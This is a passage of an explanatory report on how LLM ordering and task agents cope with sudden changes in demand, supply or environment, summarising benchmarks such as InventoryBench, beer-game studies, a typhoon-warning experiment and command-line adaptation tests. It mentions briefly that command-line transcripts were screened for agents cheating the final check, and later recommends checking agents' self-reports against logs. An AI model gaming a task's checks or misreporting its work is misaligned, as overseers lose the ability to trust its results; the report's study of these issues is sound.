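| Temporary surge or dip | 0.651 | 0.595 | 0.644 | 0.668 |
| Random deliveries | 0.154 | 0.353 | 0.385 | 0.218 |
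| All 1,320 problems | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.501 |

The first five rows leave out random deliveries, while the sixth includes every demand pattern and the H&M products.

Overall, the model beats the rule, but its lead comes entirely from the random deliveries. Without them, the rule alone averages about 0.59 and the model alone about 0.57. The rule counts every outstanding order as incoming stock, including orders that will never arrive. In one problem, it recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units of a strap top as on order. Several of those shipments were still missing after four or more periods, so the model counted only 390 units and ordered 210.

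After a jump in demand, the model beat the rule only when combined with it. Ten periods after demand rises from 100 units a period to 200, the rule's average is still 133, because 20 of its 30 records show the old level. A model that detects the jump can enter a forecast close to 200. This helps less when leftover stock costs little, because the rule then adds a large buffer to its average. Mixing old and new figures enlarges that buffer by raising the rule's estimate of how much demand varies. If leftovers are cheap enough to justify a critical fractile of 0.95, the rule's target is about 225 units despite its slow average. After a jump, with immediate delivery, the model's forecast raised the score from 0.710 to 0.818 at a fractile of 0.5, but only from 0.955 to 0.964 at a fractile of 0.95.

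When the model chose the order quantity alone, it did worse than the rule after demand jumped, as did the other two models in the study, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini. Baek and colleagues note that language models can struggle to keep track of goods on order, which the rule does with simple arithmetic.

The pattern most like panic buying is the temporary surge or dip, in which demand changes for ten periods, then returns to its old level or settles at a new one. In these cases, using the model's forecasts raised the score by only 0.017, and having the model revise the rule's orders lowered it slightly. When a series had two changes, neither combination improved the score. The model therefore helped most when a change lasted.

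Gemini 3 Flash also treated random variation as a change in demand. In one problem, demand was stable, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. After demand of 122, 121 and 145 in successive periods, the model recorded a shift to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150. Demand in the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

The forecasting experiments showed that people also overreact to noise when demand is stable. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine experiments on human decisions, including one of those forecasting experiments, with older language models that had no special training in reasoning. The models often reproduced people's typical errors but not the spread of people's answers. If a retailer used one model in all its shops, the model's errors might therefore cancel out less than those of many different managers.

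### Indifference to the cost of leftovers

InventoryBench sets the critical fractile, the share of periods that should end with stock left over, at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. At 0.5, holding a leftover unit for one period costs as much as selling a unit earns. At 0.95, it costs a nineteenth as much, so a good buyer should hold far more stock.

With the rule alone, stock was left over in 47% of periods at the lowest fractile and 60% at the highest. With Gemini 3 Flash alone, the share rose only from 74% to 76%. Delays and lost orders keep any method from matching the fractile exactly, but the model hardly responded to it.

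This could be very expensive. With stable demand and a four-period delay, the model alone scored 0.015 at a fractile of 0.5, and the rule scored 0.519. At 0.95, where large stocks do little harm, the model scored 0.842 and the rule 0.876.

A manager who wants to put household staples first, as Amazon did in 2020, can do so with a conventional ordering rule by raising the penalty for running out of them. These results suggest that giving an LLM agent a higher penalty may not be enough. A written instruction to put staples first might work better, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

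### What the benchmark leaves out

InventoryBench omits one of the main difficulties of 2020, which was that sales understated demand when shops sold out. In the benchmark, the buyer learns the true demand in every period, even after a stockout. The H&M problems treat recorded sales as true demand, and the researchers chose products that sold in at least 50 of the year's 52 weeks, partly to avoid frequent stockouts. The benchmark therefore can't be used to find out whether an LLM agent would infer higher demand when a shop sells 150 packets and runs out, or repeat the rule's mistake of treating those sales as the full demand.

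The rule is also a weak baseline because it never discards old data. Exponential smoothing would have adapted faster, and retailers can add statistical tests for sudden shifts. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that no single standard procedure handles all ten of their demand patterns, while a language model can attempt them all without special preparation. That is an advantage, but the comparison doesn't show that a language model outperforms a well-chosen statistical method for any particular kind of shift.

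The results also depend on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, all three arrangements using the model scored about 0.46, barely above the rule's 0.445. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested. The detail pages of InventoryBench's public leaderboard break results down by delivery time and by whether demand is invented or real. The total for invented demand combines jumps with stable series and trends, so a better total wouldn't necessarily mean better handling of sudden shifts.

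### People with the model's advice

Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each played up to three simulations based on H&M products, with a different division of work in each. The researchers ran the rule and the model on the same products without people.

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the rule's order | 0.466 |
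| Model, after seeing the rule's order | 0.482 |
| Model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the model's order and reasons | 0.534 |

People did best when they made each decision with the model's advice. Guiding the model every four periods did no better than leaving it alone, and the small difference between those two scores could be due to chance. This is probably partly because a person who placed each order could correct a mistake immediately, while a person who gave guidance might have to wait several periods. Baek and colleagues warn that stronger models or more frequent guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

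Participants often departed from the model's advice just after demand spiked. In later periods, they also ordered more of the third product than the model suggested, because some shipments had never arrived and the model didn't always detect this. For a blazer, they ordered less in summer and more towards autumn.

The average might be higher only because weak players copied the model while strong players ignored it. To test whether advice made anyone better than both their own judgement and the model, the researchers compared the distribution of scores with advice against the scores people could reach by using whichever of the two was better. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less using the better of the two, but only 30% of those with advice do. However the people in the two groups are matched, at least 70% − 30% = 40% must have gained from the advice. This method gives minimums of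 60%, 30% and 36% for the three products, but the average gain per person was clearly above zero for only one of them.

The online grocer's managers probably did harm in 2020, but the classroom participants had easier corrections to make. The simulation showed the participants the true demand, and some of the orders they checked relied on shipments that would never come.

### Different orders in the same situation

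An average score doesn't show how much an agent's decisions vary. Long and colleagues measured this variation in the beer game, a supply-chain exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from one another with delays. Customer demand is 4 cases a week for four weeks and then 8 for the rest of the game, a mild but lasting change. They had four copies of one model run the companies and repeated the same 25-week game 30 times.

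| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Customer demand, instructions and starting stock were identical in every run, so the differences came from the models. Orders still varied widely between runs when customer demand stayed at 4 cases throughout, so part of the instability does not come from adapting to change.

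The supply chain amplifies chance variation much as it amplifies real changes in demand. If the retailer's target is 10 cases too high one week by chance, the retailer orders 10 extra cases, then 10 fewer the next week when the target returns to normal. The wholesaler reacts to these orders as if they were changes in demand.

Long and colleagues describe this with a simplified model in which every company uses an order-up-to rule. Each company multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by the ratio from the classic bullwhip formula, which was 5.2 for the settings in the pasta example. Three such steps separate the retailer from the factory, so the chance variance in the retailer's orders is multiplied by 5.2³, or about 140. LLM agents don't follow this rule exactly, so the figure only illustrates how small differences can become large ones.

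A common way to make a model's answers more consistent is to ask it many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order, and neither made the runs noticeably more consistent. They conclude that the model lacked a stable ordering policy and made systematic errors, such as reacting too strongly to unfilled orders or neglecting goods already on the way. Taking the most frequent answer does not remove such errors, because the model repeats them when asked again.

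A spending limit worked better. With total spending capped at twice total customer demand, Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell by about 22% and its highest cost by 45%. But the researchers knew the demand when they set the limit. A retailer that budgeted for twice its normal pasta sales would block necessary orders if demand tripled and stayed at that level. Long and colleagues also point out that a tight limit can stop an agent from responding to a real shock.

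Extra training helped most. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than others in the same group. Demand in these games varied randomly around a fixed average, yet the trained model also performed well in a game where demand suddenly doubled. This is encouraging, but the test had only one jump, and demand never fell back. When the researchers trained a separate model for each company using only that company's costs, the chain did worse than with no extra training.

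In a 20-week version of the game, seven of the 11 student teams had lower costs than GPT-5 mini, whose average was 2,142. The median team's cost was 1,735, but four very expensive games raised the students' average to 3,207, so GPT-5 mini's average was a third lower. The researchers had also left out a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920. Qwen-3 4B did much better than GPT-5 mini, with costs 77% below the students' average.

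### A fire at the supplier

Newer models have also produced very different results from identical starting conditions. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna in a supply chain of four companies. Customers wanted about 12 units per period for 12 periods. Each model played six games, and in three of them a fire in period 5 destroyed the supplier's stock and stopped its production for three periods.

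With all three models, orders varied more than customer demand. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a standard order-up-to rule. Much of this variation came from ordering in batches. One GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units, although there was no fixed charge per order to make larger batches cheaper.

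The models met at least 94% of customer demand in every game. But the fire was a weak test of their ability to keep customers supplied, because each company started with 24 units, about two periods' worth of demand, and even a script that only passed on the orders it received met all customer demand.

The experiment is more informative about testing agents than about fires. At first, the simulation recorded a failed call to a model as an order of zero. This affected 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 decisions and 8 of GPT-6 Luna's. Recording a missing decision as a decision to buy nothing is like treating a closed shop's zero sales as a lack of demand.

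Amar fixed this and ran the games again. For GPT-6 Luna, the games with the fire had contained no failed calls in either round, yet the results still differed greatly. In one game, the factory's orders varied 6.9 times as much as demand in the first run and 113.4 times as much in the second. The averages for the factory led to opposite conclusions:

| GPT-6 Luna's factory | Without the fire | With the fire |
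|---|---|---|
| First round | 63.6 | 59.5 |
| Second round | 17.1 | 99.4 |

In the first round, the fire appeared to make no difference, but in the second it appeared to make orders almost six times as variable. Failed calls may have affected the first-round games without a fire, but they can't explain the change between rounds in the games with a fire. Amar therefore concludes that three sets of demand figures are far too few to show how a given model responds to a given disruption.

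### A warning that may be wrong

A language model's clearest advantage over a formula is that it can read a warning. But a warning doesn't show how much to buy, as H-E-B's managers found in early 2020. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested how well LLM agents turn a warning into an order, though with a shock to supply rather than demand.

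Their supply chain consists of an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, with a port between the factory and the importer. On day 11, all four companies are warned that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, the probability changes to 70% or 30%. If the port closes, it stays closed from day 17 to day 19 and then takes time to clear the waiting cargo. The researchers based these conditions on port records from 240 past storms.

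A conventional rule can also use the warning if somebody translates it into a number. The importer loses about 12 units of supply in a three-day closure, so a 50% chance of one means an expected loss of 6. The researchers had the importer add a buffer proportional to this loss, and half the expected loss worked best. This saved little because the extra stock cost money whenever the port stayed open.

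The study compared the rule with two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI on ten demand series. The table shows how many extra units each chain ordered after the warning when the update pointed towards the port, and how the warnings changed its expected cost. The last column shows how fully the agents counted goods already on order when deciding how much more to buy.

| Who places the orders | Extra units | Change in cost | Goods on order counted |
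|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, half buffer | 7.0 | −7.8 | 100% |
| Rule, full buffer | 14.0 | −2.0 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | +17.0 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | +26.3 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | +61.9 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | +169.4 | 27% or less |

The warning raised average costs in each of the four chains that the models ran, by about 16% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Costs rose on all ten demand series for the two Claude models, but on only seven for GPT-6.2 Sol and five for GPT-6.1 Terra, so the average increases for the OpenAI models could be due to chance.

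False alarms caused between 44% and 90% of the extra cost. But even in the runs where the port did close, the warning didn't save any of the four chains money on average. When the update lowered the reported risk to 30%, the rule with a full buffer ordered less than normal to use up some of its extra stock. Claude Sonnet 5.5's chain still ordered 5.4 units more than normal that day.

Some agents stocked up at the wrong point in the supply chain. The port supplies only the importer, but retailers and wholesalers run by three of the four models also stocked up noticeably, which took goods from the importer before the closure. The warning also raised costs when all four companies in the rule-based chain added buffer stock. This resembles shops hoarding scarce goods. Joo and colleagues cite another simulation, of drug shortages, in which early alerts more than doubled LLM buyers' stockpiles while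 total supply stayed almost the same.

The agents also ordered at the wrong time. Orders took four days to arrive, so only those from days 11 and 12 could arrive before the port closed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 placed 27% of its extra orders on those two days, compared with 38% to 51% for the other models. During the closure, its chain ordered even more, although the goods couldn't arrive until the port reopened. The importer's backlog was three times as large as in the same closure without a warning.

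Undercounting goods on order helps explain these mistakes. Suppose a company needs 20 units, has 8 in stock and has another 12 on the way, so it doesn't need to order more. If it counts only 27% of the 12, or about 3 units, its total comes to 11 and it appears to be 9 short. Human players in an older beer-game experiment counted about 34% of the goods on the way. In the typhoon experiment, the model that counted the smallest share also lost the most, though four models are too few to show that this was the cause.

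The experiment tested only one wording of the instructions and one typhoon. The models ran at a low reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one. Ten demand series are enough to detect a large loss but not a small gain. The agents saw stock and outstanding orders as separate figures, and Joo and colleagues suggest testing whether showing them the total helps.

In all of these experiments, a seller that runs out of stock can still see demand. In the beer game and the typhoon chain, unfilled orders stay on record as a backlog, and the companies in *MANGO Arena* receive their customer's full order even when they can't fill it. The experiments therefore can't show how an LLM agent would have handled the misleading sales records of March 2020.

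### How much ordering do LLM agents do?

Before the pandemic, retailers such as Otto already let conventional software buy goods without human approval. Use of LLM agents appears to be more limited. Baek and colleagues write that, at the core of modern inventory management, software makes recommendations and experts make the final decision. Long and colleagues report that most uses of language models in supply chains have been narrow tasks, such as forecasting demand or deciding when to restock. Both 2026 papers are general descriptions by researchers, not surveys of retailers, and they don't show how many companies let a language model place orders without approval.

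Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by the company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent manages stock, orders and prices, and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. This is closer to a shopkeeper's job than choosing one order quantity. But the main score averages results over five simulated years, so it can't show how an agent handled one week of unusual demand.

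*E-Commerce Bench*, which tested 18 models on running a simulated online shop, shows that a high final balance can hide weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning 100,000 into 1,431,425, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. An agent could also make a large profit for the year despite running out of stock during the one week when demand tripled.

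## Do agents outside retail notice that their environment has changed?

Agents outside retail often notice that something is wrong but fail to work out what has changed or to revise their plan. Noticing, diagnosing and revising are separate abilities. Statistical alarms such as CUSUM only detect that something is wrong, as did the Ocado security software that mistook customers for attackers. InventoryBench combines all three abilities in one profit score, but several experiments from 2026 on other kinds of work help to separate them.

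### One broken assumption at the command line

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use a computer's command line to process files, install programs or train models. Plans for these tasks usually rely on assumptions that the instructions don't mention. For example, an agent that has to save a file in a certain folder will assume that it can write to that folder. The researchers might make the folder read-only while keeping the instructions and the final check the same. The agent can still finish if it restores write access first.

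The researchers used GPT-5.5 to build these pairs of original and altered tasks. GPT-5.5 first attempted the original task several times. If at least one attempt succeeded, it listed the assumptions behind its approach, changed the environment so that one of them no longer held, and wrote a new solution. A pair qualified only if the new solution worked in the altered environment, the old one failed there, and GPT-5.5 then solved the altered task at least once without being told about the change. Finally, GPT-5.5 reviewed the transcripts to confirm that the successful attempts adapted to the change and didn't cheat the final check.

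Without these checks, many changes would not affect the agent or would make the task impossible. But the researchers kept only changes that defeated a known solution, so the results don't show how often ordinary software changes stop an agent.

Seven models made five attempts at each task. The table shows the share of successful attempts on the largest test set, which has 140 pairs.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop in points |
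|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

On the two other test sets, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Scores on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks, but about 12 points lower than either on the altered versions.

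### Where the agents got stuck

In over 90% of attempts at the altered tasks, the agents used the part of the environment that had changed. To find out how they reacted to the change, Singh and colleagues had a judge based on GPT-5.5 label every turn in the transcripts. Two of the models noticed the change equally often but responded very differently.

| Share of attempts at altered tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
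|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the plan | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

Grok-4.20's biggest drop-off was between recognising the change and diagnosing it. The models that adapted poorly tended to repeat the approach that had just failed. On average, they took less than one extra turn on altered tasks, while those that adapted better took 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns.

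Singh and colleagues mainly conclude that agents often encounter evidence of the change but fail to diagnose it and revise their strategy. This fits Grok-4.20 better than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 revised its plan almost every time it recognised the change, so most of its failures probably came from the one in five attempts in which it never recognised it. The judge was based on GPT-5.5, so it may also have rated that model's transcripts more leniently.

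The researchers then added a description of the change to the instructions, without advice on how to respond. This recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. For example, an agent that fell from 90% to 60% and rose to 81% when told of the change would have recovered 70% of its loss. An agent given the description doesn't have to notice or diagnose the change itself, so the remaining loss reflects the difficulty of finding a plan that works. For the same reason, the test can't show how much of the recovered loss came from failing to notice the change and how much from failing to diagnose it.

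More reasoning time helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the altered tasks at its low reasoning setting and 61.9% at its high one, but Kimi-2.6 did best at its medium setting.

Agents can also ignore surprises that would help them. Engländer (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions where agents could find them. In over 90% of attempts at one set of tasks, agents saw documentation of a command that returned the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. An agent might reasonably regard a ready-made answer as cheating, so this isn't clear evidence of inattention. But like the command-line study, it shows that information can reach an agent without affecting its plan.

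### Training on altered environments

Ordinary training made a small model much better at the original tasks but only a little better at the altered ones. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it passes the final check. They trained each version on 8,000 tasks that did not appear in the test.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
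|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| As above, with the agent stating the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

In the last version, the agent labels each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for sensible sequences of these labels added at most one point on the altered tasks.

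These gains may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of change, because the same method produced the alterations for both training and testing. On a harder test set, training on altered tasks raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Training on altered tasks clearly helps, but a different training method did nearly as well using only ordinary tasks, reaching 26.3% success on the altered ones.

### Newer models and a hidden rule

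The newest model in the command-line study was GPT-5.5. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models, including the newer GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a more artificial problem. The agent handles a series of cases in a field such as finance or healthcare. Each case is a list of numbers, and a hidden rule determines which of four responses earns the highest reward. Before each batch, the agent can invent test cases and see the reward for every response. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. One number stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third is reversed.

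A score of zero means the agent did no better than guessing, and 100 means it always chose the best response. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62. Six of the models had learned enough of the rule for the change to lower their scores, which fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change and ended 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

The agents also had to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end, which directly measures whether they could tell what had changed. On a scale where 100 means that an agent reported every change and no false ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64, GPT-6 Sol 48 and GPT-6 Luna 10. The two descriptions were identical in 36% of the episodes where the researchers could compare them. Some of these agents may have noticed that their results had worsened without knowing why, so identical descriptions don't prove that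 an agent noticed nothing.

When the agents had to run tests before every batch, the average number of different test cases rose from 34 to 54, but the average score fell by 2 points. Letting the agents keep the records of past cases raised the average score by 9.4 points. The agents could apparently learn from good evidence but were poor at choosing tests that would produce it.

Newer models still have trouble with unannounced changes, at least in this setting. The study didn't include the strongest models available at the time. It also used different tasks from the command-line study, so we can't compare their scores to measure how much adaptation has improved between model generations.

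### A downturn in a simulated business

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on managing the finances of a simulated lending company for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million. Each month, the agent can request funding, close the books to get an accurate account of the company's finances, or do nothing. Requests can fail, and money takes one to six months to arrive. If cash falls below zero, the run ends, so the agent can't recover the way an agent at the command line can after it hits a problem.

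The economy follows anonymised historical data, and the agent isn't told when conditions will worsen. Conditions worsened around months 40 to 60, when most failures occurred. Han and colleagues report that 16% of the runs by 11 models lasted all 132 months, although the survival rates they list for the individual models average 19%. The table shows some of these rates, with two finance professionals for comparison.

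| Who managed the finances | Runs that survived | Average peak cash |
|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | $181 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $100 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $54 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $52 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $39 million |

The professionals raised money early and had more than $150 million within about 20 months. Survivors also had more time to accumulate cash, so the amounts in the last column are partly a result of survival as well as part of the reason for it.

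This reserve doesn't show that the professionals foresaw the downturn, since a cautious manager might build one without knowing when trouble will come. The professionals may also have had an advantage, because they may be the same two experts who had earlier checked the simulator's complete results. The stated experience of the two pairs matches (over 8 and over 14 years).

The simulation therefore mainly measures preparation, but two of the failures Han and colleagues examined resemble failures to notice and to revise. GPT-5.4 explored the company's situation in the first month, then did nothing in 99% of all months, so it had little chance of noticing a change. Qwen3.5-397B ran forecasts throughout but never closed the books. The forecasts depended on its own assumptions and kept confirming its optimistic plan until the cash was almost gone.

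In September 2026, Lu, Chen and colleagues ran the simulation with four models (*Procedural Graphs*). Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived 44% of runs, Grok 4.1 Fast 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had survived half its runs in the earlier study. That study ran each model only about five times, so small differences in survival rates between models mean little.

Lu and colleagues then gave the agents step-by-step guidance, such as checking the cash forecast before deciding whether to raise money. Survival rose to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 40% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The guided agents asked for money during stable months. In a separate test, guidance that a model had refined over several rounds in the simulator raised survival from 0% to 85%. But the economy follows the same path in every run, so this guidance may suit that sequence of crises better than others.

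### Why a long history can mislead a model

An LLM agent's model usually doesn't change during a task, so the agent learns only from its context, which is the text it receives before each decision, including its instructions and earlier results. A longer history provides more evidence if the environment is stable, but after an abrupt change it also contains more evidence about conditions that no longer exist. The 30-day sales average had the same problem, but a planner could see how much weight it gave each day and shorten the window, whereas nobody sets how much weight a language model gives to different parts of its context.

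Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of research on this problem, judge a record by its effect on the agent's decisions:

value of a record = expected result with the record − expected result without it

Records of the same age can differ in value after conditions change. In March 2020, an order from January might still have shown how long a supplier took to deliver, while the sales figure beside it was misleading. The survey lists several ways agents can misjudge records. In "context inertia", the old history outweighs new results, so the agent changes its behaviour late. In "stale imitation", it copies actions that worked well before the change. In "over-forgetting", the opposite mistake, it discards records that would be useful if the old conditions returned. The survey describes how these failures arise but doesn't measure how common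 they are.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how missing information about a change affects the error of small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Each network was given a series of examples and had to predict the next value, but the relationship between inputs and values changed partway through. A network given the timing of the change in advance stopped using the old relationship at once. Its error on the first prediction after the change rose only to about the level expected with no data, since it had no examples of the new relationship yet. Networks that weren't given the timing kept using the old relationship, and their error on that prediction was almost ten times the level expected with no data.

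If the researchers revealed the change one step later, the network immediately caught up with the one that had known in advance. Without this help, a network needed several more examples. But it performed about as well as the best possible method for its information, Bayesian model averaging. This method makes a forecast for every possible date of the change and weights each by its probability:

forecast = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

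Here f₁ is the forecast if the change happened on the first possible date, and w₁ is the probability of that date given the data so far. Suppose a shop manager thinks there is a 30% chance that daily pasta demand is still 100 packets and a 70% chance that it has jumped to 300. The forecast is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 300 = 240. Each new day of sales shifts the weights, so even an ideal forecaster adjusts with some delay. The networks that weren't given the date of the change also made larger errors before it, because their forecasts had to allow for the chance that it had already happened.

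These networks had an easier task than an agent whose environment changes unexpectedly. Every sequence they trained on contained exactly one change, always within the same narrow range of positions, so training had prepared them for it.

Dudley and colleagues also gave an existing forecasting model the dates of policy changes that affected infectious diseases in Thailand. This reduced its error by about 25% in forecasts made shortly before a change, without retraining. In every version of the test, they also told the model whether the policy was likely to raise or lower the number of cases, so the 25% is the extra benefit of the date. The benefit shrank as new data arrived.

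### Memories that go out of date

Some agents store facts for later conversations, and those facts can become outdated without anyone correcting them. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers a user's city, commute and allergy. The user complains about an answer that relied on their old city. If the assistant then stops trusting only the stored city, it may still give bad advice about the commute, but if it stops trusting its whole memory, it ignores an allergy the user still has.

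RegimeCouncil is a small program that decides when the agent should use a stored fact. Once feedback arrives, it compares answers with and without that fact:

d = score with the fact − score without it

One rule is to use a remembered fact if its latest d was positive. The other is to use memory if the latest 32 values of d across all facts add up to a positive total. The program follows the first rule unless the second would have scored better over the last eight questions with feedback. If the user has moved, for example, the latest d for the commute may still be positive because it dates from before the move. A run of bad results on other facts can then stop the assistant from relying on the remembered commute.

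The researchers used GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both much older than the best models of late 2026. RegimeCouncil beat the better of the two fixed rules in all 30 main tests, by a median of 7.3 points on questions where the rules disagreed. The gain over all questions was smaller, with accuracy rising from 67.9% to 70.2% in one test. Switching rules helped most when groups of facts went out of date together. In one such test, RegimeCouncil was 94.2% accurate on questions where the rules disagreed, compared with 66.3% for a version that consulted the second rule only when a fact had no clear record of its own.

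The method did worse when feedback was slow. With 16 stored facts, it fell behind the better fixed rule once feedback was delayed by eight questions, and it was 24.4 points behind at a delay of 96 questions. A variant that kept the switch but also used the second rule for facts without a clear record was still 6.2 points ahead at that longer delay.

RegimeCouncil detects harm and revises how the agent uses its memory, but does very little to identify what has changed. It can stop an assistant from using the old city even if it hasn't found out the new one. Kang and colleagues also removed dates from the conversations so that the agent couldn't just choose the newest information. An agent that can see when it stored each fact may have an easier task.

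The method also depends on feedback that reveals the mistake, which sales figures may not do after a stockout.

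## Which lessons carry over to autonomous agents, and which do not?

The practices that helped retailers in 2020 involved conventional software that staff could inspect and stop. We can only infer that they would also help with LLM agents, and the inference holds only where the reason a practice worked also applies to agents.

Governments already recommend versions of several of these practices. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, covers approvals, fallbacks and training for companies that deploy agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, contains similar advice focused on security. Both deal mainly with agents that make mistakes, exceed their authority or are compromised by attackers. An abrupt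 change in conditions is a different problem, because an agent can work exactly as its designers intended and still order the wrong amount.

### Watching outcomes and outside signals

A system's measured error is an unreliable warning when its actions affect the data. In case B of the pasta example, the stockout hid most of the forecast error. Instacart's engineers noticed their problem through an outcome, the share of ordered items that shoppers found.

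The same reasoning applies to any agent that reports on its own work. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against system logs. This lesson probably carries over best because it doesn't depend on what kind of system makes the decisions.

Finding an outcome to watch is difficult. Staff can count empty shelves the same day, but if an agent negotiates a year's contract with a flour supplier, a bad result may not show for months. IMDA also notes that agents act at machine speed and produce so many logs that companies struggle to learn anything useful from them. Extra monitoring would add to the false alarms that already troubled retailers with 100,000 products.

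The lesson about using outside signals is more doubtful for agents, at least if the signals go straight to the agent. Typhoon warnings raised average costs in all four supply chains that language models ran. In the beer game, Long and colleagues tested the effect of extra information by adding a coordinator that could see the whole chain. When it gave every company the current week's customer demand, costs fell by about 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. When it instead gave them five weeks of demand history and an analysis of volatility, the more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone.

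Figures on stock and goods on order helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. This counts against the idea, raised after the typhoon experiment, of showing agents the total of the two. It may be better to send outside news to a person or a separate monitor to decide whether the agent's instructions need to change.

### The price of an order cap

IMDA suggests that companies require human approval when an agent does something atypical, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A similar rule for the pasta shop, which normally orders 100 packets a week, would require approval for any order above 200.

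Suppose the shop in case A applies this cap every week and nobody approves a larger order. The first order after the panic begins is then 200 packets instead of 540. Suppose also that the back room holds 600 packets in reserve. The table compares a surge that ends after two weeks, when demand falls to 60, with one in which demand stays at 300.

| Result | No cap | Cap of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Surge passes: spare stock at the end of week 6 | 444 | 60 |
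| Surge passes: reserve is full again | Week 4 | Week 6 |
| Demand stays at 300: reserve at the end of week 6 | 470 | 0 |
| Demand stays at 300: unmet demand by the end of week 6 | 0 | 300 |

If the surge passes, the cap leaves the shop with 384 fewer spare packets at the end of week 6, although another 181 are still on their way. If demand stays at 300, the reserve is empty after week 3, and from then on the shop leaves a third of demand unmet.

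With a margin of 90 pence and a cost of 10 pence for each spare packet, the cap saves about £38 in the first case and loses £270 in the second. Let q be the chance that demand stays high. The cap pays on average if

q × 270 < (1 − q) × 38

which means that q must be below about 12%. If each spare packet cost £1 instead, the cap would save £384 and would pay up to a chance of about 59%. These sums stop at week 6, and each further week under the cap would lose another £90 if demand stayed high.

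If a manager lifts the cap after one week, while the panic continues, the ordering rule makes up the shortfall with an order of 784 packets. The two orders then total 984, the same as without a cap, and if the surge passes, the shop still has 444 spare packets at the end of week 6. If demand stays high, the shop loses 100 sales because of the week's delay. A short-lived cap therefore helps only if somebody learns something about demand before lifting it.

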